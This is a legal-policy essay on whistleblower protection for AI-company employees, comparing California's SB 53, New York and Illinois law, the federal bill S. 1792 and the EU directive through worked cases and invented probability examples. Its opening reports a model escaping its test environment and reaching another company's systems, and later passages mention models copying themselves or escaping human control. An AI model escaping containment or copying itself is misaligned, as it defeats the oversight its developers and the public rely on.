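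In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government. An employee who maintained the test environment and had found a hole in it would know better than anyone that a model could get out, but might have no idea whether it could then do $1 billion in damage.

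A breach of law is often much easier for an outsider to recognise than a catastrophic risk. If a rule requires test logs to go to the safety team, a technician can see that a log was not sent. If the company announces that a test found nothing, anyone with the results can check them against the announcement. Neither person needs to know any biology. But if no rule has been broken, they have to judge whether the risk is catastrophic, which is the question they are least able to answer.

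The high threshold also affects covered employees who see only part of the evidence. For example, one team might know that a model can plan the production of a pathogen, a second that the filter meant to block such requests fails half the time, and a third that the company will release the model next week. Together these facts may show a catastrophic risk. A safety researcher who knows only the first might reasonably think that the filter works. With a lower threshold, one fact would more often be enough.

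### An engineer with a test result

Before SB 53 became law, LawAI imagined a company whose internal tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking, can give extremely effective help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the safety tests wants to tell the government. SB 53 now protects that employee because their job is to assess such risks. An employee without that responsibility who made the same discovery would not have the same protection.

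Suppose an engineer who trains models and has no safety duties tests a new model with a set of biology questions. The answers are good enough to alarm a biologist on her team. She wants to send the answers to the safety team, but her manager tells her not to, because the release is three weeks away. Assume for now that she is not a covered employee. Her position then depends on what the company has promised and published, and on whether it is a large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

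| Situation | Breach she could point to | Statutory protection |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer, before release; framework does not promise to pass on such results | None that is clear | None that is clear |
| Large developer, before release; framework promises that such results go to the safety team | The manager's order breaks the framework | Yes |
| Large developer, after it reports publicly that the model gives no such help | The public report is false or misleading | Yes |
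| Large developer; the results appear only after an accurate public report | None, unless the company repeats the claim | None, unless the company repeats the claim |
| Smaller developer; its public report does not mention weapons | None that is clear | None that is clear |
| Smaller developer; it publicly denies that the model gives such help | The denial is false or misleading | Yes |

**Before release**, nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer, so the company has no critical safety incident to report. The company has not yet said anything about the model that could be false. She may expect a misleading report at the launch, but it is unclear whether section 1102.5 protects a warning about a breach that has not happened yet.

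The engineer's remaining option is the judge-made public policy exception, which Luskin thinks gives AI employees in California significant rights. She could argue that SB 53 shows that the state wants to hear about catastrophic risks. The company would reply that the Legislature considered reports of lawful dangers and chose to protect only covered employees. A court would decide between these arguments only after she had lost her job.

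If the framework promises to share results, the manager's order to hold them back is itself evidence of a breach, and the engineer can report it before the release. She can tell the Attorney General, another government agency, or a colleague with authority to correct the problem, which probably includes the head of the safety team. The law protects her if she sends the results to the safety team or refuses to hold them back. Under a vaguer framework, the company could have dismissed her for sending them.

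But the company need not make such a promise. The California law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including internal governance and the review of risk assessments before release. Sharing results with the safety team is not among them. If the framework promises to share results "where appropriate", the manager can say that sharing them was not appropriate. A company can also withdraw a clear promise, although it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Deleting a promise to keep the safety team informed would probably attract questions.

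**After a misleading public report.** A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. Suppose the company writes that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, but the engineer's results show that it does. She can now report a false statement and hand over her results as evidence. Because the false statement breaks the law, she can also rely on the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials in confidence.

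The company could try to avoid this by careful drafting. The Act requires it to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, and the engineer's test was not one of them. A sentence such as "our framework assessments found no meaningful help" might be literally true but still misleading. If managers knew of a contrary result when they published it, the engineer would have a good argument that it was misleading.

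The Act makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the safety team wrote the public report without ever seeing the engineer's results, its members acted in good faith, and the manager who kept the results from them may have given the company a defence. That defence ought to fail, because the manager also acts for the company and knew the truth, but a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts. The Attorney General would have to show that the company broke the law, whereas the engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that it did.

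Her protection may also come too late to prevent harm. If the company has published the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot take them back.

**Results that appear later.** The engineer might discover a risk two months after the company published an accurate report. Ganz and Koch point out that the company has no duty to update its assessment when it discovers a new risk. She would have a breach to report only if the company repeated its reassuring claim after learning of the risk, perhaps in an interview or in the report on its next model.

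**A smaller developer.** A frontier developer below the revenue line needs no framework, and its transparency report need only cover matters such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It can therefore release the model without mentioning weapons, and the engineer has no breach to report. If it publicly denies the danger, she can report the denial, because the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller developers too. The section of the Act that sets fines names only large developers, but her protection does not depend on whether anyone can fine the company.

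This all assumes she is an employee. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A contractor with the same results would generally have no protection under section 1102.5 or SB 53 in any row of the table.

### An invented calculation

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the separation between the two groups could matter. A company has 1,000 staff, of whom 50 are covered. Eight people see evidence of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Each covered person among them has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. Staff who aren't covered never report.

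If the law protects all eight, and each has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If it protects only the 50 covered employees, and the eight are a random selection of the staff, each has a 5% chance of being covered and so a 0.5% chance of reporting. The chance of at least one report is then about 4%. If managers keep the evidence from all covered employees, the chance is zero.

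Most of that fall happens without any concealment. With only 50 covered employees, there is about a two in three chance that none of the eight is covered, even if nobody has tried to exclude covered employees. A report would be nearly as unlikely at a company that shares information haphazardly as at one that hides it.

But at most companies, safety staff presumably see more evidence of danger than a random selection of employees would. Suppose that three of the eight would normally be covered. The chance of a report is then 27%, and a manager who keeps the evidence from those three reduces it to zero. Deliberate concealment therefore reduces the chance of a report most at a company that usually keeps its safety team well informed.

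The assumption that unprotected people never report is too strong. Kokotajlo, for example, was prepared to give up his equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI. In the next table, each unprotected person reports with a small probability, and the other numbers stay the same.

| Chance that an unprotected observer reports | All eight protected | Eight drawn at random, 50 of 1,000 staff covered | Covered employees kept out |
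|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 4% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 11% | 8% |
| 2% | 57% | 18% | 15% |
| 5% | 57% | 35% | 34% |

The size of the loss depends mainly on how much protection changes people's behaviour. If protection raises a person's chance of reporting from 1% to 10%, the narrow definition loses most of the reports that broad protection would bring. If it raises that chance only from 5% to 10%, the loss is much smaller, and in the random case it hardly matters whether managers also keep covered employees out.

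Two simplifications probably make broad protection look better than it is. The calculation assumes that the eight people decide independently, but they may all follow one respected colleague. If that colleague has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance of a report is 10%, not 57%. The calculation also treats every report as useful, although people without safety training would presumably raise more false alarms. However, the AI Whistleblower Initiative did not expect an overwhelming number of reports, because it guessed that only hundreds or low thousands of people would be in a position to make them.

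### Could the engineer be covered after all?

The worked case assumed that the engineer is not a covered employee, but the Act's definition may be broad enough to include her. She ran a test that revealed a risk, so in an ordinary sense she assessed it. If courts read the definition broadly, evidence would be much harder to keep from covered employees, because they would work in every technical department. Assuming that unprotected staff never report, increasing the number of covered employees from 50 to 400 raises the chance of a report in the random case from 4% to 28%.

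This is the most promising reply to the concealment argument, but it has two weaknesses. The definition covers an employee "responsible for" dealing with the risk, and a company has some control over who has that responsibility. It could state in every job description that only the safety team assesses catastrophic risk. A court might consider what the engineer actually did despite her job description, but her single test is weaker evidence of responsibility than a regular part of her job would be.

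An engineer who trains models also has to decide whether the law protects her before any court does. If she learned about the law from CalMatters (2025), she read that it protects employees whose work "involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents". That summary leaves out people who manage or address the risk, so she could easily conclude that the law does not cover her. A broad reading of the law would help her win a lawsuit, but it would do little to encourage her to report if she did not know about that reading.

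### How far the company's other duties help

Another reply is that a company can hardly conceal a serious danger for long without breaking some other part of SB 53, and that any employee may report the breach. This is often true of a large developer. It must publish something about catastrophic risk with every new model, so if it has a bad result, it has to disclose it, lie about it or word its report very carefully.

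One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the Act on an online forum, thought that the ban on false statements would encourage companies to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than a statement that might turn out to be misleading. Another replied that the Act also requires companies to publish their frameworks and assessments, which limits how much they can leave unsaid. The first reader answered that the incentive would remain in interviews and blog posts, where the Act doesn't require companies to say anything. Both seem right, so the engineer's protection is most likely to come from the documents that a large developer must publish, and a smaller developer can deprive her of it by saying very little.

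The ban may reach further than its critics and defenders assume. The Institute for Law & AI describes it as a ban on publishing false statements, but the Act forbids a developer to "make" them and does not mention an audience. If the safety team asks whether there are more biology results and a manager falsely answers no, that might be a false statement about catastrophic risk, and so a breach. The company would object that a remark from one employee to another is not a statement by the company, and a court might well agree. But if the broader reading is right, managers can stay silent about a result but cannot deny that it exists, and a safety team could make concealment riskier for them by regularly asking precise questions in writing.

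The state's Office of Emergency Services offers less. It must set up a way for any member of the public, including an engineer, to report a critical safety incident. But the form is for incidents, with entries for the date and the reasons the incident qualifies, and the engineer has only a test result and a worry. The office must review reports from companies and "may" review those from the public. Nothing in that part of the Act protects an employee who uses the form, though section 1102.5 already protects her if she reports a breach of law to the office.

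### Would a company want an uninformed safety team?

A company that withholds evidence from its safety team harms itself, because the team cannot fix a weakness it does not know about, and the withheld results would look terrible in court if a disaster followed. The Act adds a small incentive. An employee who does not know that the company has already notified the state of an incident may report the company for failing to do so, which the institute notes is a reason to keep staff informed. This incentive does not apply to dangers that have yet to cause harm.

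These are good reasons to doubt that many companies would adopt concealment as a policy, but weaker reasons to expect every manager to pass on every result. A manager who misses a release date suffers for it at once, while the harm from a disaster is uncertain, may come years later and falls mostly on other people. In the weeks before a launch, people may not be thinking about the company's long-term interests.

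A company may also have honest reasons for secrecy. It may restrict biological test results because a leak could help someone build a weapon. When the engineer's manager tells her not to send them on, she may not know whether the reason is caution or concealment. If a security rule leaves out the safety team by mistake, it keeps evidence from covered employees just as deliberate concealment would.

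Informal conversation is probably the most serious practical obstacle to concealment, and the calculation above does not include it. The engineer might mention the results to a friend on the safety team over lunch, and her manager might never find out who had passed them on. She would have no protection, but she would run less risk than by calling the Attorney General, and her friend could then make a protected report if the evidence were strong enough.

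Suppose managers have kept all covered employees away from the evidence, and each of the eight people who saw it has a 3% chance of telling the safety team. If anyone does, ten members of the team learn of it, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it to the authorities. The chance of a report is then about 14%, although none of the eight contacts the authorities. If legal protection for telling the safety team raised the 3% to 10%, the chance of a report would be about 37%. On these invented numbers, protecting the eight only when they tell the safety team would achieve roughly two thirds of what full protection for them achieves. In their guide, Ganz and Koch recommend similar protection for employees who report to anyone they believe in good faith can fix the problem.

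## How other laws and bills draw the line

An engineer in New York who found the same alarming biology results would be protected if they reported them. The state's general whistleblower law covers serious dangers to the public even if nobody has broken a law, and it applies to employees in every industry and job. California's Legislature could have copied broader models like this one, but it protected reports of lawful dangers only when they concern catastrophic risks and come from "covered employees". Congress has considered one of those models for AI companies, and the European Union has taken a different approach.

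### Four ways to define a protected report

A legislature can protect only reports of breaches of law, as section 1102.5 does, or only reports of catastrophic risk, as SB 53's new section would if it stood alone. It can protect both, as California now does for covered employees. Or it can protect reports of breaches and of any substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of deaths.

In 1978, Congress first protected civil servants who report dangers, and it strengthened that protection in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. New York and Illinois later used nearly the same wording in laws that cover private companies, while the Federal Railroad Safety Act uses looser wording.

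| Law | Who may report | Dangers they may report | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | Reasonable |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | Reasonable |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" | In good faith |
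| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Employees of railways and their contractors | "a hazardous safety or security condition" | In good faith |

All four also protect reports of breaches of law, although the railway statute mainly covers breaches that concern safety, security or misuse of public money.

Until January 2022, New York's law protected private-sector workers only if their employer had broken a law and the violation created a substantial and specific danger. A lifeguard who reported a dangerous but lawful slide had no claim. The law now protects workers who report either a violation or such a danger. It also covers reports that employees make as part of their job. SB 53 does not expressly cover those reports when the danger is lawful.

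A New York employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She can skip that step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment. An engineer whose manager had ordered her to keep quiet could probably use the second exception.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. Illinois has been another exception since January 2025, when amendments to its general whistleblower law took effect. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, appears to have no whistleblower clause, but employees there can already report dangers under section 740. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI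 Goes Federal*. The state's general law already covers reports of both breaches and dangers, whatever SB 315 provides for whistleblowers.

The railway wording has no equivalent of "substantial". A track inspector can report a loose joint without working out how many passengers a derailment would injure. That suits an industry in which most people can recognize a hazard. AI companies disagree about what counts as a hazard, so if a statute protected reports of any "hazardous condition" in a model, a court would have little basis for deciding which reports qualified.

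### What "substantial and specific" means in court

The trade associations that opposed SB 53 called its danger test too subjective. The wording is vague on first reading, but it dates back to at least 1978, when the Senate committee behind the civil service law explained it with two examples. The law would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who warned that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained in general terms that the agency did too little for the environment.

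The leading case is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post that she had too few officers. She said accidents had increased on a parkway near Washington, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department dismissed her. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that her remarks about the parkway had disclosed a substantial and specific danger.

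The court considered the likelihood and timing of the harm, which bear on whether a danger is specific, and its severity, which bears on whether the danger is substantial. A worker gets no protection if the harm would follow only under speculative or improbable conditions. But the risk of a few more car accidents was enough, which supports Sayidali and colleagues' argument that courts have not required a catastrophe.

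These factors suit some AI dangers better than others. If a released model explains how to make a nerve agent, and its filter fails half the time, the danger resembles the inadequate cooling system. Something else has to go wrong before anyone is hurt, but the defect exists now and the employee can describe it. A researcher who believes the next generation of models may escape human control in five years has a much weaker case, because the harm is distant and she can't say how it would happen.

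Small chances of enormous harm are harder to judge under the ordinary danger test. Suppose a safety researcher thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that a model will help someone kill 100,000 people. That averages out to 200 deaths, far more than the parkway would cause, but a court that looked first at likelihood might call the danger improbable. SB 53 has the same problem, because it requires a "specific and substantial danger" as well as a catastrophic risk. A law that protected any report of a foreseeable catastrophic risk, as SB 53's early drafts did, might protect this researcher better.

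The vagueness objection has some merit, but a numerical threshold doesn't remove the vagueness, because the employee still has to forecast the number. The stronger objection to the danger test is that it can take years to find out whether a report met it. Chambers got her job back in 2011, more than six years after her dismissal.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill proposes a danger test for AI companies and sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to address the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress.

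The bill protects reports of two kinds of "AI violation". The first is any breach of federal law related to AI, or committed while developing, deploying or using it. The second is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Under the second, the engineer with the biology results could go to the government before the release without first finding a broken promise or a false statement.

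Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that the words "failure to appropriately respond" are the bill's main weakness. They wrote their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act has no such requirement and that the bill does not define an appropriate response. A worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker had no protection.

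They somewhat overstate the burden of proof. The bill also protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so she would only have to prove that she had good reason to think the response was inadequate. An order from her manager to keep the results from the safety team would be a very good reason.

The wording is worse for someone who speaks up early. Suppose a tester finds one morning that a model will plan a nerve gas attack, and tells her supervisor at once. The company hasn't failed to respond, because nobody has had time to. If the supervisor dismisses her that afternoon, the company can argue that she reported a danger but not a failure to respond to it. A court might reject that argument, since dismissing her is not an appropriate response, but her claim depends on what she reasonably believed when she spoke. Workers who know of a danger but not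 what other departments are doing about it would have a similar difficulty.

Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in the wording and would delete it. One possible benefit is that it discourages outside reports about dangers a company is already fixing. But Congress could achieve that by making an inadequate response a condition only for outside reports, with exceptions for emergencies and concealment like New York's. The law would then always protect a worker's first warning to a supervisor.

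The bill separately protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. This is much easier to show than a danger, because the worker doesn't have to show that the thief would hurt anyone. An engineer who finds a model's weights on an unprotected server may have no idea what a thief would do with them. However, the technology must match or exceed the state of the art at the time, so a lapse that exposed last year's model might not count. The definition also requires that a person acquire the technology, so it fits theft by a foreign spy better than a model copying itself to another machine, although a worker could report the copying as a danger.

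The first part of the definition of "AI violation" covers only federal law. Gitau and colleagues object that this would leave out breaches of SB 53 and other state AI laws, and they would add breaches of state law that relate to AI. The gap matters little for employees in California, whom section 1102.5 already protects, but more for contractors, whom it doesn't cover. Ganz and Koch similarly recommend in their guide that if a new law protects more kinds of people than the old one, it should restate the protection for reports of lawbreaking. Otherwise the additional people would be protected only when they report dangers.

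Even the bill's broad definition of a worker leaves out some outside testers. Researchers at an evaluation firm may test a model under an unpaid partnership, with no employment or contract with the developer. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone given access by a company to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, as a warning about narrow definitions. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under it, many because the worker worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed parent company. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

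The bill's remedies go well beyond SB 53's. A worker who wins must get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. A company could not use an arbitration agreement to keep her out of court. The bill contains no fine, though, and Gitau and colleagues propose one of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that would be up to $5 million, 500 times California's maximum. They also want the law to mention lost equity and visas explicitly, since an AI worker may lose far more than a salary.

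### Where the bills stood in December 2026

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee responsible for labour. Twenty-two groups sent the chair a letter of support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Chuck Grassley's office, but the bill did not pass. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 as introduced already covered them.

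In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had released a much larger proposal in the House on 4 June, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) borrows most of its whistleblower rules from S. 1792, but it drops the security vulnerability category and defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law only.

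Section 113 of the draft protects reports of breaches, but it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil service law, one of which contains the substantial and specific danger test. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the draft as protecting only reports of breaches. A company might object that the paragraph with the danger test concerns disclosures by federal employees. That reading would make the reference almost useless in a section about AI companies, so a court would probably let private workers report dangers too. If it did, they would have the danger test without the words "failure to appropriately respond". Writing the test out in full would be much safer than relying on the reference.

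The ambiguity matters because the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. General laws such as section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would survive. SB 53's whistleblower chapter might not, though California could argue that it regulates employment, not model development. If the chapter were overridden and courts read section 113 narrowly, a safety researcher in California would lose her existing protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. If courts read section 113 broadly, she and the engineer outside the safety team would both gain wider protection.

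The draft would also make some concealment unlawful. Large developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors and give them timely access to unredacted records and staff on request. If an auditor asked for the biology results and a manager withheld them, any employee or contractor could report a breach of federal law. But the audit section penalises offences such as refusing access or misrepresenting facts in a report to the government. A company would not commit one of these offences merely because its auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

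Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules on catastrophic risk went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines such risk almost as SB 53 does but also includes help in making cyber weapons. Saxena describes the bill's provisions on publication, safety plans, incident reports and outside review, but does not mention whistleblower protection. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

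According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Congress had not settled the defence bill by 1 December, and members were pressing to add restrictions on AI chip exports. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own rules, and might proceed without Obernolte. So none of these proposals was law at the start of December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but S. 1792 has sponsors in both parties, so it could survive the change of control.

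### Europe's route

The European Union protects people who report breaches of its law, but it has given AI companies duties so broad that many dangers count as breaches. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches in listed fields such as product safety, transport and data protection. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly violating it. The people the directive protects include contractors, volunteers, job applicants and those who help a whistleblower.

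Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to infringements of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include serious effects on public health and safety, and to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. A company would probably infringe the duty to mitigate if it released a model it knew would help people make biological weapons, with safeguards its own staff thought were easy to defeat. Its employees could report that breach under the directive, although the same release might be dangerous but legal in California.

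Under this approach, the employee does not have to estimate how many people might die, but she still has to judge whether the company's measures were adequate. Her protection also depends on how strictly regulators interpret the duty. A report about a danger outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk would need to fall under some other EU rule to be protected. The directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so an engineer who works in San Francisco probably could not rely on it if her employer dismissed her.

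The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, more than eight months before the protection took effect. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the channel, call it the world's first to specialise in AI. They note that the directive generally requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. They argue that without such deadlines, people expect nothing to happen and keep quiet.

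### Five cases

The designs differ most clearly when applied to the same facts. In the table below, any employee may report, so only the subject of the report matters. The breaches column includes state and federal law, and catastrophic risk has SB 53's meaning. The cases are:

- a lawful release of a model that gives expert help with biological weapons;
- a model that coaches users in building a conventional truck bomb that could kill 200 people;
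- a model that could, unsupervised, cut off a small town's power in winter and cause about 40 deaths;
- a technician who copies old results into the record of a safety test that the company's published framework requires, for a model that everyone agrees is harmless;
- a leading model's weights on a server that hundreds of people could copy from without needing access.

| Case | Breaches only | Catastrophic risk only | Both | Breaches plus substantial and specific danger | S. 1792 |
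|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the response was inadequate |
| Conventional explosives | No | No | No | Probably | Probably, if the response was inadequate |
| Risk of 40 deaths | No | No | No | Yes, if likely enough | Yes, if likely enough and the response was inadequate |
| Falsified test record | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it broke federal law |
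| Badly secured weights | Only if the company promised better | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |

A list of the ways a catastrophe can happen may leave some out. A truck bomb, for example, is not on SB 53's list of weapons, however many people it might kill. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting reports of danger regardless of how the harm would occur. If a legislature insists on a numerical threshold, they would accept SB 53's numbers without its list, which would protect a report of the truck bomb but not of the power cut. The danger test would normally cover both, although a company could defend itself by showing that its model added nothing to instructions already available online.

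The falsified record is the best argument for protecting reports of legal breaches as well as reports of danger. This one false entry would hurt nobody, but a company that invents harmless results may also invent results that could hurt people. If reports of breaches are protected, the technician also does not have to explain how a minor false entry endangers the public.

The security of model weights is a hard case for every design except S. 1792. A court could find a substantial and specific danger only if someone stole the model and then used it to do harm, and the employee may know nothing about either. California requires a large developer's framework to address the security of unreleased weights, so the employee may be able to show that the developer broke a commitment in its framework, unless the framework is too vague.

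If staff can report only breaches of the company's own policy, each firm commitment gives them one more thing to report, so a careful lawyer will advise the company to commit to less. A company that promises to restrict access to its weights to 20 named people takes a risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. SB 53 reduces the incentive to commit to less a little by fixing the subjects that a large developer's framework must address. The danger test reduces it further, because staff could report a serious danger whatever the company had promised, but some incentive would remain because a firm promise would still make minor failures reportable.

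### Secrets and dangerous details

The usual answer to worries about leaked trade secrets and dangerous details is to protect only reports made to recipients who can keep them confidential, but the proposals only partly do this.

S. 1792 protects reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, but not to the press or a rival. It doesn't require recipients to keep the report or the worker's identity secret. Ganz and Koch would require that both stay confidential, that workers can report anonymously, and that recipients have enough technical expertise to assess the reports. An employee can also limit the risk of a leak herself. For example, she can tell an agency that a model passed a particular weapons test without sending the model's answers, and the agency can arrange secure access if it needs them.

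Reporting to a recipient who must keep the information confidential doesn't remove the employee's own legal risk over trade secrets. S. 1792 protects a "lawful act" of providing information, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If an employee reports a danger that breaks no law and attaches a secret test result, the company could argue that sharing the result was unlawful and that she has therefore lost her protection. The bill calls a poor response to danger an "AI violation", which might help her, but it doesn't forbid such a response. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for all protected disclosures, which would resolve this problem.

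Even people who want strong protection disagree about whether it should cover reports to the public. Their guide advises against protecting such reports, saying this would be unprecedented in the United States. In the same month, both signed the paper by Gitau and colleagues, which recommends protection if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. The claim about precedent is wrong for civil servants, since Chambers made her protected remarks to a newspaper, but such protection is rare for employees of private companies. The EU directive allows public disclosure in circumstances similar to those in the paper. An AI law would need a separate rule for dangerous technical details, because an employee who publishes how to get round a model's safeguards may help an attacker before the company can fix them.

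## What economic models and laboratory experiments show

A company's decision whether to share evidence with the employees allowed to report it depends partly on what it stands to gain or lose. Economists have modelled a similar choice in criminal gangs, which fear the police much as a company may fear a regulator. They have also studied when witnesses dare to speak, and have tested whistleblower protection in experiments that paid students to play employers, employees and prosecutors.

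### How a gang decides who knows what

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to Organize Crime*, ask how a group that fears detection should spread information among its members. Suppose Ann, a gang member, tells Bob something that incriminates her. Bob can now punish her if she lets the gang down, so she is more likely to do her share. But if the police catch Bob, they catch Ann too.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac's 2006 working paper models this for a gang of N members. A member who cooperates loses c and gives every member, himself included, a benefit λ. Each member would rather leave the work to the others because c is larger than λ, but the gang gains from each extra cooperator because Nλ is larger than c. Suppose the police catch each member with probability α, and a member who is caught loses b. If Ann confides in Bob, she is also exposed when the police catch him but would have missed her,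 which adds an expected loss of bα(1 − α). If she cooperates only because of Bob's threat, telling him is worthwhile when Nλ − c is greater than bα(1 − α).

If the police are equally likely to catch any member, the gang does best either to divide into pairs who know only each other's secrets or to share nothing. If they are much more likely to catch some members than others, the gang does better with a hub, where the members most likely to be caught tell their secrets to the member least likely to be caught and learn nobody else's.

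Secrecy reduces cooperation within the gang, because members who cannot punish each other may stop working together, and a hub whom nobody can punish may do no work himself. If watching everyone equally would not stop the gang from sharing secrets, the police do best to watch everyone except one member. The gang then has reason to make the unwatched member its hub, and he may contribute nothing.

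When the model is applied to an AI company, the chance that an employee goes to the authorities takes the place of the chance that the police catch a member. Under SB 53, covered employees are presumably the most likely to go to the authorities when a danger breaks no law. The model then predicts that the company will keep evidence from them. Baccara and Bar-Isaac think the same trade-off can arise in lawful firms, which work better when staff are well informed but lose more when a rival hires them away.

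A gang, however, shares secrets so that its members can punish each other, whereas a company already has contracts, salaries and the power to dismiss. The company tells its safety team about a bad result because the team may be able to fix the problem. So the people most likely to report a danger are also the most useful people to tell, which is not true of the gang's riskiest members.

Unlike a gang member, who does not choose to be caught, a safety researcher also chooses whether to report. If the company deals with the danger properly, she may have nothing to report, so the company has a way to reduce its exposure without hiding anything. But the model assumes that the gang picks the arrangement that is best for its members as a group, which a manager with a launch date to meet may not do.

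The model also suggests a possible drawback of broad protection. If every employee were equally likely to report, a company might share less with all of them, since equal risk in the model leads to small cells or to no sharing at all. But Ann starts out as the only person who knows the secret and can keep it to herself, whereas a company cannot train and test an AI model without some of its engineers seeing the results. Broad protection would cover those engineers even if the company told nobody else.

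### When a report gives away its author

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a witness who can report misconduct to an authority and a wrongdoer who can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes only after a report, any intervention reveals that the witness talked. The wrongdoer then knows when to retaliate, so the witness may keep quiet, and an authority that responds too closely to reports can end up receiving none.

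Their remedy is to make interventions less revealing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will report a certain company this year. If the regulator inspects only after a report, an inspection proves that somebody talked. If it inspects 70% of the companies it receives reports about and 20% of the others, an inspection means there is only a 28% chance that somebody did. The regulator need not ignore any reports to get some of this benefit. If it inspected every reported company and still inspected 20% of the others, the figure would be 36%. (These numbers are invented.)

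SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections, so if the Attorney General asks a company about one particular biology test, its managers will probably guess that an employee reported it. The employee is in more danger if few people knew about the test.

A narrow law can shrink the list of suspects even when many people have seen the evidence. Suppose eight people saw it, and three of them are covered employees. A manager may reason that the other five would not have risked their jobs, which leaves three suspects. If the law protected all eight, the manager would have eight suspects. SB 53 forbids the company from punishing the three, but they may struggle to prove that a dull assignment or a lukewarm reference was a punishment.

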